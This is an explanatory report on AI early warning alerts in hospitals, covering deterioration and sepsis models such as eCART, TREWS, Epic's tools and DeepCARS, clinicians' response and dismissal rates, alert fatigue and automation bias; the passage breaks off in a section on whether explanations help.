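# AI early warning alerts in healthcare: how clinicians respond, who should act, and who is responsible

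## What is an AI early warning alert, and how could it make care proactive?

An AI early warning alert is a message to hospital or clinic staff that a patient is at high risk of becoming seriously ill. Software generates it from data in the electronic health record (EHR), the system staff use to keep patients' records and order tests and treatment. The software estimates the chance of an event such as death, transfer to intensive care, or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It sends an alert when the estimate passes the alert threshold, a level the hospital has chosen. These alerts are a type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a specific patient when they are making a decision.

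Hospitals want these alerts because much ward care is reactive, meaning that staff respond once a patient is visibly worse. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes how hospitals now find deteriorating patients as "reactive, rather than proactive". Early signs often appear hours before anyone calls the rapid response team, staff with critical-care skills who come to the bedside of deteriorating patients outside intensive care. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026), abnormal measurements are often present about 24 hours before the transfer or death. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes the failure to notice these signs to a dependence on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. High-reliability industries add a backup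 so that one failure does not bring down the whole system, and an automated alert could serve as that backup on a ward.

Proactive care means responding to an estimated risk before the patient looks ill. It makes sense only if warning signs appear in the record early enough and earlier treatment changes the outcome. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026) describes evidence on the second condition from a study of nine hospitals by Chanu Rhee and colleagues. A simple bedside score identified patients with suspected sepsis for whom later antibiotics were associated with higher mortality. An association in past records doesn't prove that the delay caused the deaths, but it suggests that delay may harm some patients more than others.

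### One patient, from chart to bedside

Duke's own deterioration system, in use since May 2025 on units that provide a level of care between an ordinary ward and intensive care, shows how the parts work together. A hypothetical patient on one of these units could be a 70-year-old woman who had bowel surgery two days ago.

At 02:00 a nurse measures the patient's vital signs and enters them in the EHR: 20 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation of 95% on room air, systolic blood pressure of 112, a pulse of 98, a temperature of 37.9 °C, fully alert. None of these readings would worry a tired nurse. At 04:30 the laboratory files blood results showing that her kidney function has worsened. Every 20 minutes the software pulls new data and recalculates her risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours, and at 04:40 the estimate crosses the threshold. A nurse on the response team receives a page with the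 patient's record number, her bed, the word HIGH and the time of the calculation. The page gives no reason for the estimate. Further pages about this patient then stop for six hours.

The nurse then reads the chart, sees that the pulse has risen by 20 beats a minute since the afternoon, and goes to the bedside to measure again. The patient is taking 22 breaths a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 94%, a systolic blood pressure of 104, a pulse of 108 and a temperature of 38.4 °C. She phones the doctor on call, who orders antibiotics, fluids and a scan. The scan shows a leak from the bowel, and the patient returns to surgery that morning instead of collapsing at noon.

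The nurse *responded* when she recorded her evaluation of the alert and *confirmed* it when she agreed that the patient was in danger. The alert led to *action* only when the doctor changed the treatment, so a hospital can have a high response rate without changing any patient's care.

### Points on a chart and models that read the record

Hospitals have used simpler versions of the calculation since the 1990s, called early warning scores, which use a points system to turn vital signs into a number for the risk of deterioration. Britain's Royal College of Physicians introduced the best known, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) report in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* that NHS England now requires NEWS2 in ambulances and acute hospitals.

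Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff give 0 to 3 points to each of six measurements, with more points the further a value is from normal: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. A patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the maximum total is 20. A ward nurse assesses patients who score 1 to 4, a ward doctor or acute-care nurse urgently reviews those who score 5 or 6, and a team with critical-care skills carries out an emergency assessment of those who score 7 or more. Patients who score 3 on any single measurement also need urgent review. The College says a clinician's concern always overrides a reassuring score.

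The invented patient scored 2 at 02:00 on the bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), with one point each for oxygen and pulse. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets the next measurements for that score four to six hours later, between 06:00 and 08:00. Her score was already 6 when the nurse came at 05:00. The points system would probably have flagged her too, one to three hours after the nurse's visit.

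An early warning model uses machine learning to find which patterns in past records came before deterioration, so nobody has to assign points by hand. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, trained on 901,491 admissions. It uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

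The model uses 97 inputs, including age, laboratory results, time of day, nurses' notes on skin and mobility, and trends over time, whereas NEWS2 does not include age, frailty or blood tests. Even so, the four most influential inputs were breathing rate, oxygen delivered, blood pressure and heart rate. Part of the gain comes from using the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, while NEWS uses the latest one. The model also differs in timing, recalculating whenever a new observation reaches the EHR. Its output is a score from 0 to 100 representing the risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, but the score is not a percentage. In the test on past admissions to 21 hospitals, only 9% of readings at 93 or above came before such an event.

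The names that recur in the research are these:

- **Epic Deterioration Index**: a general deterioration score from Epic, the EHR vendor, and the most widely available of its kind.
- **eCART**: the model just described, from the company AgileMD.
- **Rothman Index**: another commercial deterioration score. It and eCART were the only general scores with clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2024.
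- **Advance Alert Monitor**: the in-house programme of Kaiser Permanente, a US health system.
- **Sepsis Watch**: Duke's sepsis model, which refreshes every five minutes.
- **COMPOSER**: a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, which alerts nurses.
- **TREWS**: a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University.
- **CONCERN**: a model that infers risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping.

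### What a threshold buys

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ward patients, 40 of whom will deteriorate within a day. At one threshold, the system flags 100 patients, including 20 of the 40. Its sensitivity, the share of patients who will deteriorate that it flags, is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who will deteriorate, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. If the hospital lowers the threshold so that the system flags 300 patients, including 30 of the 40, sensitivity rises to 75% and PPV falls to 10%. The system now identifies ten more patients who will deteriorate, but it also produces 190 more false alarms. Lead time, the time between the first flag and the deterioration, usually lengthens too, because patients reach a lower threshold sooner.

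Real systems face the same trade-off. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. Its lower thresholds match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, and its higher thresholds match how well a NEWS of 7 avoids false alarms. Three of the six scores appear here.

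| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS 5 | 51.5% | 9.5% | 31 hours |
| eCART 94 | 52.2% | 17.3% | 22 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index 41 | 50.7% | 6.3% | 31 hours |
| NEWS 7 | 31.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| eCART 97 | 42.5% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index 54 | 24.2% | 14.5% | 1 hour |

A points score that a nurse can add up by hand beat a widely available AI product at both levels, so the label "AI" is a poor guide to how well a tool performs. eCART did better than either, but this study and the eCARTv5 paper share several authors, and both papers list AgileMD among their affiliations.

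The percentages treat every reading separately. Counted by admission, eCART at a threshold of 94 fired before 84% of deteriorations, about the same as NEWS at 5, but it flagged 20% of all patients, compared with 32% for NEWS. eCART gave staff 41,540 fewer patients to check but missed 66 more deteriorations. PPV also varied between settings. At an eCART threshold of 97, it was 23.3% at Yale and 14.2% in the 21-hospital test, where both the patients and the method of counting differed. A longer lead time is not always better. For a quarter of deteriorations, eCART at 94 fired at least 94 hours ahead, when a nurse at the bedside may find nothing to treat.

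### The forms an alert can take

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) groups the ways an estimate can reach a clinician into five categories.

An alert can be a *pop-up*, which opens over the record and stays until the clinician answers it. A *displayed score* sits in a column or on a dashboard, where clinicians see it only if they look. A *ranked worklist* gathers the patients above a threshold. PARADE, for example, orders patients by their risk of drug-related harm so that pharmacists know whom to see first. A *linked order set* puts the usual treatment next to the warning. One sepsis alert, for example, lets the clinician tick a box to open the standard sepsis orders. A *page to a team* sends the warning outside the record, as Duke's system does. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications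 were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises another example, an Epic Deterioration Index programme that automatically notifies the rapid response team.

The main division is between interruptive alerts, which a clinician must answer before continuing, and passive ones, which a clinician can leave unread. In *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, Lee, Shah and colleagues (2020) reviewed 44 studies of models in clinical use. They found passive displays in 22 and interruptive alerts in 18, counting text pages and phone calls as interruptive because they distract clinicians as pop-ups do. Of the 14 studies that mentioned alert fatigue, 11 used interruptive alerts, while the team behind one passive display attributed its low use to the fact that it didn't interrupt clinicians.

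### Where the chain breaks

The invented patient did well because every step worked. Her story can fail at any of them.

The first problem is missing data. If nobody counts a patient's breaths, the model has to reuse an old value or do without one. Churpek and colleagues found gaps in breathing-rate records at one of three health systems. eCARTv5 also separated high-risk from low-risk patients least well there, though that system's patients also differed from those at the other two. The second problem is miscalculation, since staff who score by hand can assign the wrong points or add them up wrongly. *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (2016), a plan for a study of rule-based scoring, predicted that a computer would remove both errors. Even with correct arithmetic, a computer can miss a patient if its risk estimate is too low or the alert threshold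 is too high.

The message can also fail. Duke's six-hour pause between pages spares nurses repeated pages, but if the nurse finds the patient well at 05:00 and she worsens at 07:00, no new page comes until 10:40. The recipient may also dismiss the alert. Duke's earlier, rule-based NEWS alert wore out the nurses who received it and did not reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care. A nurse who agrees with the alert may still be unable to find the right doctor. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* (Ede, Kent and colleagues, 2024) describes a nurse manager with 38 patients under nine different consultants on a single shift, and cites estimates that staff fail to escalate care in 10% to 50% of cases. Some patients die despite prompt and correct treatment.

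*Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* (2026) uses the field's names for the two parts of this process: the afferent limb, where staff recognise trouble and pass it on, and the efferent limb, where others respond. A better model directly affects only part of the afferent limb. Ede and colleagues observed 151 escalations in two English NHS trusts, and in 77 of them, something other than concern about an early warning score prompted staff to call for help, such as bleeding or chest pain. Staff also recalled relatives who had noticed a patient's decline before they did.

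The Danish study *Complex models, marginal benefits* compared NEWS with a machine-learning model on more than two million admissions to 15 hospitals. The model ranked patients more accurately by their risk of dying within 24 hours. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which credits correct identifications and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. If staff are willing to act at a 5% risk, for example, 19 false alarms cancel one correct identification. By this measure, the model gained at most 1.8 identifications per 10,000 patients over NEWS. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, reports from the version in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the gain reached 78.1 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, a score that already requires an emergency assessment.

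The Yale figures look more favourable to machine learning, partly because they include transfers to intensive care, which are more common than deaths. But there too, at the lower threshold, machine learning gave fewer false alarms without finding more patients. Fewer false alarms can help the later steps indirectly by leaving nurses more time for each page, but they don't help a nurse who cannot reach a consultant.

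### When the risk runs over months

If the patient recovers and goes home, the useful predictions cover a longer period, such as whether she will be back in hospital within a month or have a stroke within a few years. Of the 44 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 16 concerned outpatients, and the most common subject across all 44 was blood clots and the drugs that prevent them.

The steps come in the same order but take longer. New data arrive only when she has an appointment or a blood test, so an estimate can be months out of date. Her family doctor may get a pop-up during a ten-minute visit about a sore knee. A nurse may find her on a worklist and have to phone her, explain a risk that she cannot feel, and persuade her to come in. Nobody can check at the bedside within minutes whether the alert was right, and a doctor who wrongly dismisses it may not find out for a year.

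The slower pace leaves time to plan, but a clinic still needs a useful intervention and staff to deliver it. Amusa and colleagues describe the transition from hospital to home at Duke, where staff discussed worklists from Epic's readmission model with case managers. They could arrange help for only about a quarter of the discharges the model flagged, because they lacked resources and a clear course of action.

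## How often do clinicians act on AI alerts, and why do they accept or dismiss them?

Published rates of response to alerts range from 6% to about 90%, and much of the variation comes from what researchers count. Researchers use "adoption" or "acceptance" to mean responding to an alert, confirming it or acting on it. Some count every alert, including repeats, while others count each patient once. If an alert fires ten times for one patient and a doctor opens only the tenth, the response rate is 10% when counted by alert and 100% when counted by patient.

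### What clinicians did with 31,591 TREWS alerts

The most detailed count concerns TREWS, the sepsis model from Johns Hopkins. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, by Henry, Adams and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, but the counts below come from its 2021 preprint, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*. Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, one of the senior authors, had a financial stake in the result. They and Johns Hopkins stand to receive revenue under the university's licence agreement with Bayesian Health, which Saria founded.

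TREWS ran in two academic and three community hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area. Its alerts are passive icons that mark flagged patients in the clinician's patient list. A physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant who clicks the icon sees the factors behind the alert, the estimated chances of sepsis and death, and the state of the patient's treatment. They can then record whether they think the patient currently has sepsis.

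Between April 2018 and March 2020, the software screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Clinicians eventually recorded an evaluation for 28,243 (89%). They evaluated 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours, the treatment window in US sepsis guidelines. They confirmed sepsis in 10,644 (38%) of the evaluated cases.

A 38% confirmation rate could mean that clinicians wrongly rejected good alerts or that most alerts were false. To tell these apart, Henry and colleagues went back through the records and counted a visit as sepsis if signs of suspected infection and of organ dysfunction appeared within 48 hours of each other. They adjusted for chronic illnesses that can look similar. The table combines their counts, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from a rounded percentage.

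| Evaluated alerts | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis by the later criteria | 5,388 | about 2,200 | about 7,600 |
| No sepsis by the later criteria | 5,256 | about 15,400 | about 20,600 |
| Total | 10,644 | 17,599 | 28,243 |

Clinicians failed to confirm 29% of the evaluated alerts for patients who had sepsis by these criteria. They also confirmed 5,256 alerts for patients who did not have it, almost half of all confirmations. Their judgment matched the criteria in about 74% of cases. Dismissing every alert would have matched the criteria in about 73% of cases, because most flagged patients did not have sepsis, but it would have missed every patient who did.

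A mismatch between a clinician's judgment and the sepsis criteria doesn't always mean the clinician was wrong. Clinicians recorded whether the patient had sepsis at the time, and some patients may have developed it later. Researchers also have no agreed way to identify sepsis from old records, so the doctor at the bedside may sometimes have been right when the criteria disagreed. An acceptance rate doesn't show whether clinicians' judgments were correct, so a hospital could raise its rate by persuading doctors to click "confirm" more often without improving diagnosis.

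Henry and colleagues studied sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. After adjustment, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or left it unevaluated. But a doctor who confirms sepsis believes the patient has it, and would probably have treated that patient quickly even without the alert. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the alert from the effect of a more obvious illness.

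Clinicians may dismiss an alert and still treat the patient. Henry and colleagues identified 2,463 of these patients who had a timely evaluation and went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics, usually four days or more. Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of them, but all 712 received antibiotics within a day, so a study that counted dismissal as inaction would have misclassified them.

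Clinician characteristics predicted timely evaluation better than patient characteristics did. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than those on inpatient units to evaluate an alert within three hours, and clinicians who had recently used TREWS were 22% more likely than those who had not. Clinicians were also more likely to evaluate an alert in that time if it came between 7 am and 3 pm, and less likely if the unit had received many other alerts in the previous 24 hours. Among the patient characteristics, only an age over 70 made a clear difference.

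Patient characteristics had more influence once a clinician had opened the alert. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis if the patient was younger, lacked the key symptoms or was severely ill in general. They also dismissed more alerts between 3 pm and 7 am, while emergency clinicians and recent users dismissed fewer. Henry and colleagues suggest that on a busy evening, dismissing an alert may seem quicker than evaluating the patient and documenting the evaluation. If so, some dismissals reflect a lack of time rather than a judgment about the patient. The dismissals of alerts for patients without the key symptoms are more worrying, because doctors most need a warning when an illness is atypical.

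### Response rates at other hospitals

Henry and colleagues compare the 89% response rate for TREWS with earlier systems, whose users typically responded to 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital employed dedicated staff to review them. The comparison favours TREWS more than it should, because its rate counts visits and sets no deadline for a response, while the older range mixes different clinical tasks and interfaces. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, a study plan from 2026, cites research in which clinicians ignored or overrode 49% to 96% of decision-support alerts, leaving 4% to 51% that they accepted, which is roughly the range reported for the earlier systems.

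Predictive AI tools have better published figures. The 2026 review *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found six studies that reported how often clinicians used the tool, ranging from 45% to 89% of eligible cases, and four that reported override rates, ranging from 12% to 38%. Of the 50 studies it covered, 32 gave no information on workflow or adoption. The published figures may overstate typical use, because teams whose tool is popular have more reason to report them.

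Two AI warning tools at Yale had very different reported response rates. According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, Epic's sepsis model fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of the alerts. For eCART, which AgileMD sells, nurses entered the response pathway and completed a sepsis screen, an assessment of their own worry about the patient, or both, in over 90% of patients with a raised score. The two rates are hard to compare because the Epic figure counts alerts while the eCART figure counts patients, and because Yale tracks whether staff comply with the eCART pathway. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, treats the 13% as a sign of alert fatigue and workflow burden as much as of a poor model. The figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed, or how many of the unacknowledged alerts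 deserved attention.

Korean studies of DeepCARS come closer to measuring whether clinicians act on alerts. DeepCARS, made by VUNO, uses four vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. At Pusan National University Hospital, a high score sends a text message to the attending physician and the ward's nurses. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) examined 830 flagged patients there during a year when the mass resignation of trainee doctors had reduced the hospital from 1,178 beds to 880. Physicians took action for 489 patients (59%) and kept the other 341 under observation. Action meant a specialist consultation, a transfer to intensive care, or a formal decision with the patient or family to forgo life-sustaining treatment.

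Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, used a broader definition at Inha University Hospital. They counted any reassessment or additional treatment within 24 hours of the first alert, and found at least one of these in 1,409 of 2,906 flagged admissions (48%). The hospital's rapid response team reviewed the flagged patients and advised the ward staff, who were free to decline the advice. The review rate was therefore far higher than 48%, and reporting only those reviews would have made acceptance look almost universal. Some of the authors work for VUNO.

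Patients' later outcomes are also a poor test of whether a response was right, as results from the two hospitals show. At Inha, 1.7% of the patients who received a response died in hospital, against 2.7% of the others. At Pusan, the patients who received action died far more often than those under observation: 38.2% against 1.8% in the paper's results section, and 34.8% against 9.7% in its abstract. The most likely explanation is that physicians at Pusan acted on the patients they thought were dying. Their actions included decisions to limit treatment, whereas Park and colleagues' study at Inha excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders.

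Physicians at Pusan also knew about patients' frailty, dementia and ability to walk, which the DeepCARS score does not include. Jang and colleagues think these factors help explain why similar scores led to different decisions. Still, among patients above the alert threshold of 91, those who scored at least 94 had about 3.5 times the odds of a physician acting. But a cutoff of 94 would have identified only 64% of the patients on whom physicians acted.

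An alert can also fail to speed up clinicians' response. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) covers three smaller Korean hospitals that introduced DeepCARS without requiring any response to its alerts. For patients admitted before the introduction, the researchers calculated when the alert would have fired. After the introduction, the time from alert to critical care was 16.3 hours shorter and the time to stronger antibiotics was 2.6 hours shorter, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.066 and p = 0.523). VUNO employees co-wrote this study too.

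Clinicians act on alerts in primary care less often than on most of these. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, analysed 2.85 million alerts at a New York health system and found that clinicians acted on 14.65%. The alerts were prompts about matters such as screening, vaccination and medication, not warnings from early warning models, and a clinician saw six or seven per visit.

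| System and place | What the researchers or hospital counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS, five US hospitals | An evaluation at any time | 89% of flagged visits |
| TREWS, same hospitals | Agreement that the patient had sepsis | 38% of evaluated visits |
| Epic sepsis model, Yale | Acknowledgement of the alert | 13% of alerts |
| DeepCARS, Pusan | Consultation, intensive care or a decision to limit treatment | 59% of flagged patients |
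| DeepCARS, Inha | Reassessment or treatment within 24 hours | 48% of flagged admissions |
| Primary-care prompts, New York | Action through the alert | 15% of alerts |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank these systems because they measure different things. If a doctor checks a flagged patient, finds nothing wrong and leaves the treatment unchanged, that sound decision raises the TREWS evaluation rate, lowers the TREWS confirmation rate and counts as no action at Pusan.

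### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Doctors often complain that an alert is wrong or tells them something they already know. At Penn State's Hershey Medical Center, a rule-based sepsis alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) surveyed the hospital's trainee doctors about this alert and a linked tool for ordering treatment. Of the 67 who found one or both unhelpful, 75% said the tools often fired for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 69% said that patients with sepsis already had the right orders. The alert had no option for "already being treated", which a third of these trainees asked for. Only 92 of 673 trainees answered the survey, and annoyed trainees may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are better evidence of the kinds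 of complaint than of how common they are.

A study of Epic's sepsis model supports the complaint that alerts are redundant. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on the records of 77,000 adults in hospital. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that they measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. The model did so 87% of the time using predictions from the whole hospital stay, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 62% on data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Mirugwe reports a further drop to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, a test that doctors use when they suspect a serious infection.

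Mirugwe concludes that the model was detecting clinicians' suspicion rather than the patient's physiology. That may be too strong, because patients also become more visibly ill as sepsis develops, which would make them easier for any model to identify later. Either way, the alert gives the doctor little help, because the model performed best after she had already acted and barely better than chance before then.

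Clinicians can also doubt an alert because it comes before symptoms appear. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a community hospital. The doctors wanted to check alerts against the patient in front of them, and some worried that earlier alerts would lead to unnecessary treatment. Asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, the doctors mentioned clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

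After feedback from clinicians, the developers set TREWS at that hospital to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. The interview study attributes some of clinicians' trust in the system to this delay. But the delay also shortens the warning time, which is the main reason to use a predictive model. A hospital that adjusts its alerts so that clinicians accept more of them may therefore end up with alerts that confirm what staff can already see. That would be a serious problem for proactive care, and a high response rate would hide it.

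Clinicians also dismiss alerts that don't help them decide what to do. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Weissman, 2022) reports interviews with 15 nurses, doctors and other clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals. One described an existing pop-up that flagged possible sepsis and displayed a set of vital signs. When they had already followed the patient for days and settled on a plan, they would click it away "just to get it off the screen". A nurse objected to alerts set off by a fast pulse in a patient who had just got out of bed for the first time in two weeks. The interviewees wanted alerts to show trends, give a reason, and relate to a specific decision, such as whether to start antibiotics.

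Clinicians may not use a score that is displayed on its own. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024), 12 clinicians worked through sepsis cases in a simulated EHR that displayed an early warning score. They did not mention the score when analyzing their first case. After the interviewers pointed it out, they discussed it in later cases, but they were unsure how to interpret or apply it and still based their decisions on the clinical data. They thought the score would be more useful in a list of patients, where it could help them choose whom to see first.

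*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 studies of healthcare staff, found similar views. Staff valued a prediction most when the patient's data were unclear and the alert came with a specific intervention. Nurses preferred alerts tied to an established protocol, such as taking blood samples, which they can follow without waiting for a doctor.

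### Experience and profession

The TREWS data show that clinicians become more likely to respond to alerts as they gain experience with the tool. More experience in medicine, however, makes them less likely to find an alert useful.

*Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues, 2024) surveyed emergency staff at the University of California, San Diego, soon after the COMPOSER algorithm had flagged one of their patients for sepsis. Of 114 responses, 38% rated the alert useful, 39% were neutral and 23% found it not useful. Among physicians with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed how they managed the patient, compared with none of the more experienced physicians. Responses were self-reported, and about half of those approached replied.

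The paper's figures give little support for its conclusion that nurses saw more benefit than doctors. Nurses were more likely to think that the patient had sepsis, but this was already true before the alert. The two professions did not differ significantly in how useful they found the alert (p = 0.449) or in whether it changed their expectations (p = 0.947). They also received it in different ways, with nurses getting an advisory when they opened the chart and doctors seeing an entry on the department's tracking board.

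Interviews in England help explain why responses differ by seniority. For *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (2024), Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues interviewed 13 nurses and 9 consultants about alerts based on sepsis screening tools built into the EHR. Such tools are generally rule-based. Participants said the alerts became less useful as staff gained experience with sepsis, and were less useful on units with more senior staff per patient. They also said the alerts gave junior staff the confidence to investigate and call for help. One outreach nurse valued the alert as objective evidence that juniors can use when asking for help, "because they cannot ignore it".

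Senior staff used the same alerts for a different purpose, to decide which patients needed their attention. An emergency consultant responsible for about 60 patients could not examine each of them and relied on the electronic display to see which were in danger. The alerts were useful for this even if they taught the consultant nothing about sepsis. A survey question about whether an alert changed one patient's management would not capture that benefit.

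### Patients' race and sex

In the TREWS study, Henry and colleagues describe patient characteristics including age, severity of illness, symptoms and chronic disease, but not race or sex. The best data on race and sex come from the New York primary-care study, which involved a different kind of alert.

Before adjusting for the alert and the clinician, Viswanadham and colleagues found small differences in how often clinicians acted on alerts for different groups of patients. Clinicians acted slightly less often on alerts for Black patients than for white patients, and more often on alerts for Asian and Hispanic patients. They also acted less often on alerts for women than for men, with a ratio of 0.94. After the adjustment, no difference by race or ethnicity remained statistically significant.

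The system still treated patients unequally, because it issued different alerts for different patients. Compared with preventive-care alerts, medication alerts were less than half as likely to fire for Black patients as for white patients. Screening alerts were 12 times as likely to fire for women as for men, presumably in part because of breast and cervical screening, and clinicians were generally less likely to act on screening alerts. Two patients with the same conscientious doctor can therefore get different amounts of follow-through, because the software prompted the doctor about different things.

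Viswanadham and colleagues also tried to calculate how much of the gap came from the mix of alert types. For women, they found that the mix had a large effect, and that a small difference of about 6% in the odds of action remained when alert type was held constant. These results should be treated with caution because the calculation produced an odds ratio of about 1.8 × 10²⁸ for one group of alerts, which they say may reflect an unstable model. It is still unclear whether clinicians dismiss more sepsis and deterioration alerts for some groups of patients than for others, but hospitals that log every evaluation already have the data to answer this.

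### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians can also rely too much on alerts, following a system's output when their own judgment or the evidence should have overruled it. This is called automation bias. Some of the TREWS users Henry and colleagues interviewed feared it, and one had seen colleagues "default to having a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing". The 5,256 TREWS confirmations that the later criteria did not support may include cases of automation bias, but the records don't show which doctors the alert influenced. Henry and colleagues write that they could not measure whether the alerts led to too many antibiotic prescriptions.

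Experiments can show whether clinicians follow wrong advice, because the researcher knows which advice is wrong. The clearest example is a radiology experiment described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with made-up suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion gave a category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built up the readers' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

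| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right, and the least experienced did worst. In the COMPOSER survey, less experienced staff found alerts most useful. Less experienced staff may therefore have the most to gain from alerts but also be the least able to notice when one is wrong.

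Clinicians' stated trust in an AI recommendation is a poor guide to whether they will accept it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* is a 2026 pilot experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, read short written cases with correct and incorrect AI recommendations. They reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this result with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied on AI little overall, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. Specialists looking at images in their own field may find it easier to notice incorrect advice.

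These results may not fully carry over to a ward. Radiologists in the Dratsch experiment saw ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas nurses who receive deterioration alerts see mostly false alarms and have good reason to doubt the next one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a system make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range. When three out of four alerts are wrong, unjustified dismissal seems to be a more common danger than unjustified acceptance.

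Whether a clinician can check the output also matters, but the evidence on its effect conflicts. The TREWS doctors tended to reject warnings they could not verify at the bedside. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an algorithm more as its output became harder to verify. The difference may depend on whether the task requires a new decision. A radiologist has to choose a category for every image and can adopt the suggested one, whereas a ward doctor who doubts an alert can continue with the existing plan.

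Clinicians may also be misled when the system fails to alert. TREWS did not flag 1,772 of the 9,805 visits with sepsis (18%). A doctor who has come to trust the system might take the absence of an icon as reassurance, and would have no false alert to question. The experiments described here tested wrong suggestions but not missing ones, so the size of this risk on wards is unknown.

### Do explanations help?

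Experiments in medical imaging have mostly not found that showing clinicians why a system produced its output helps them accept more of its good advice and reject more of its bad advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction. When the software also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the prediction alone.

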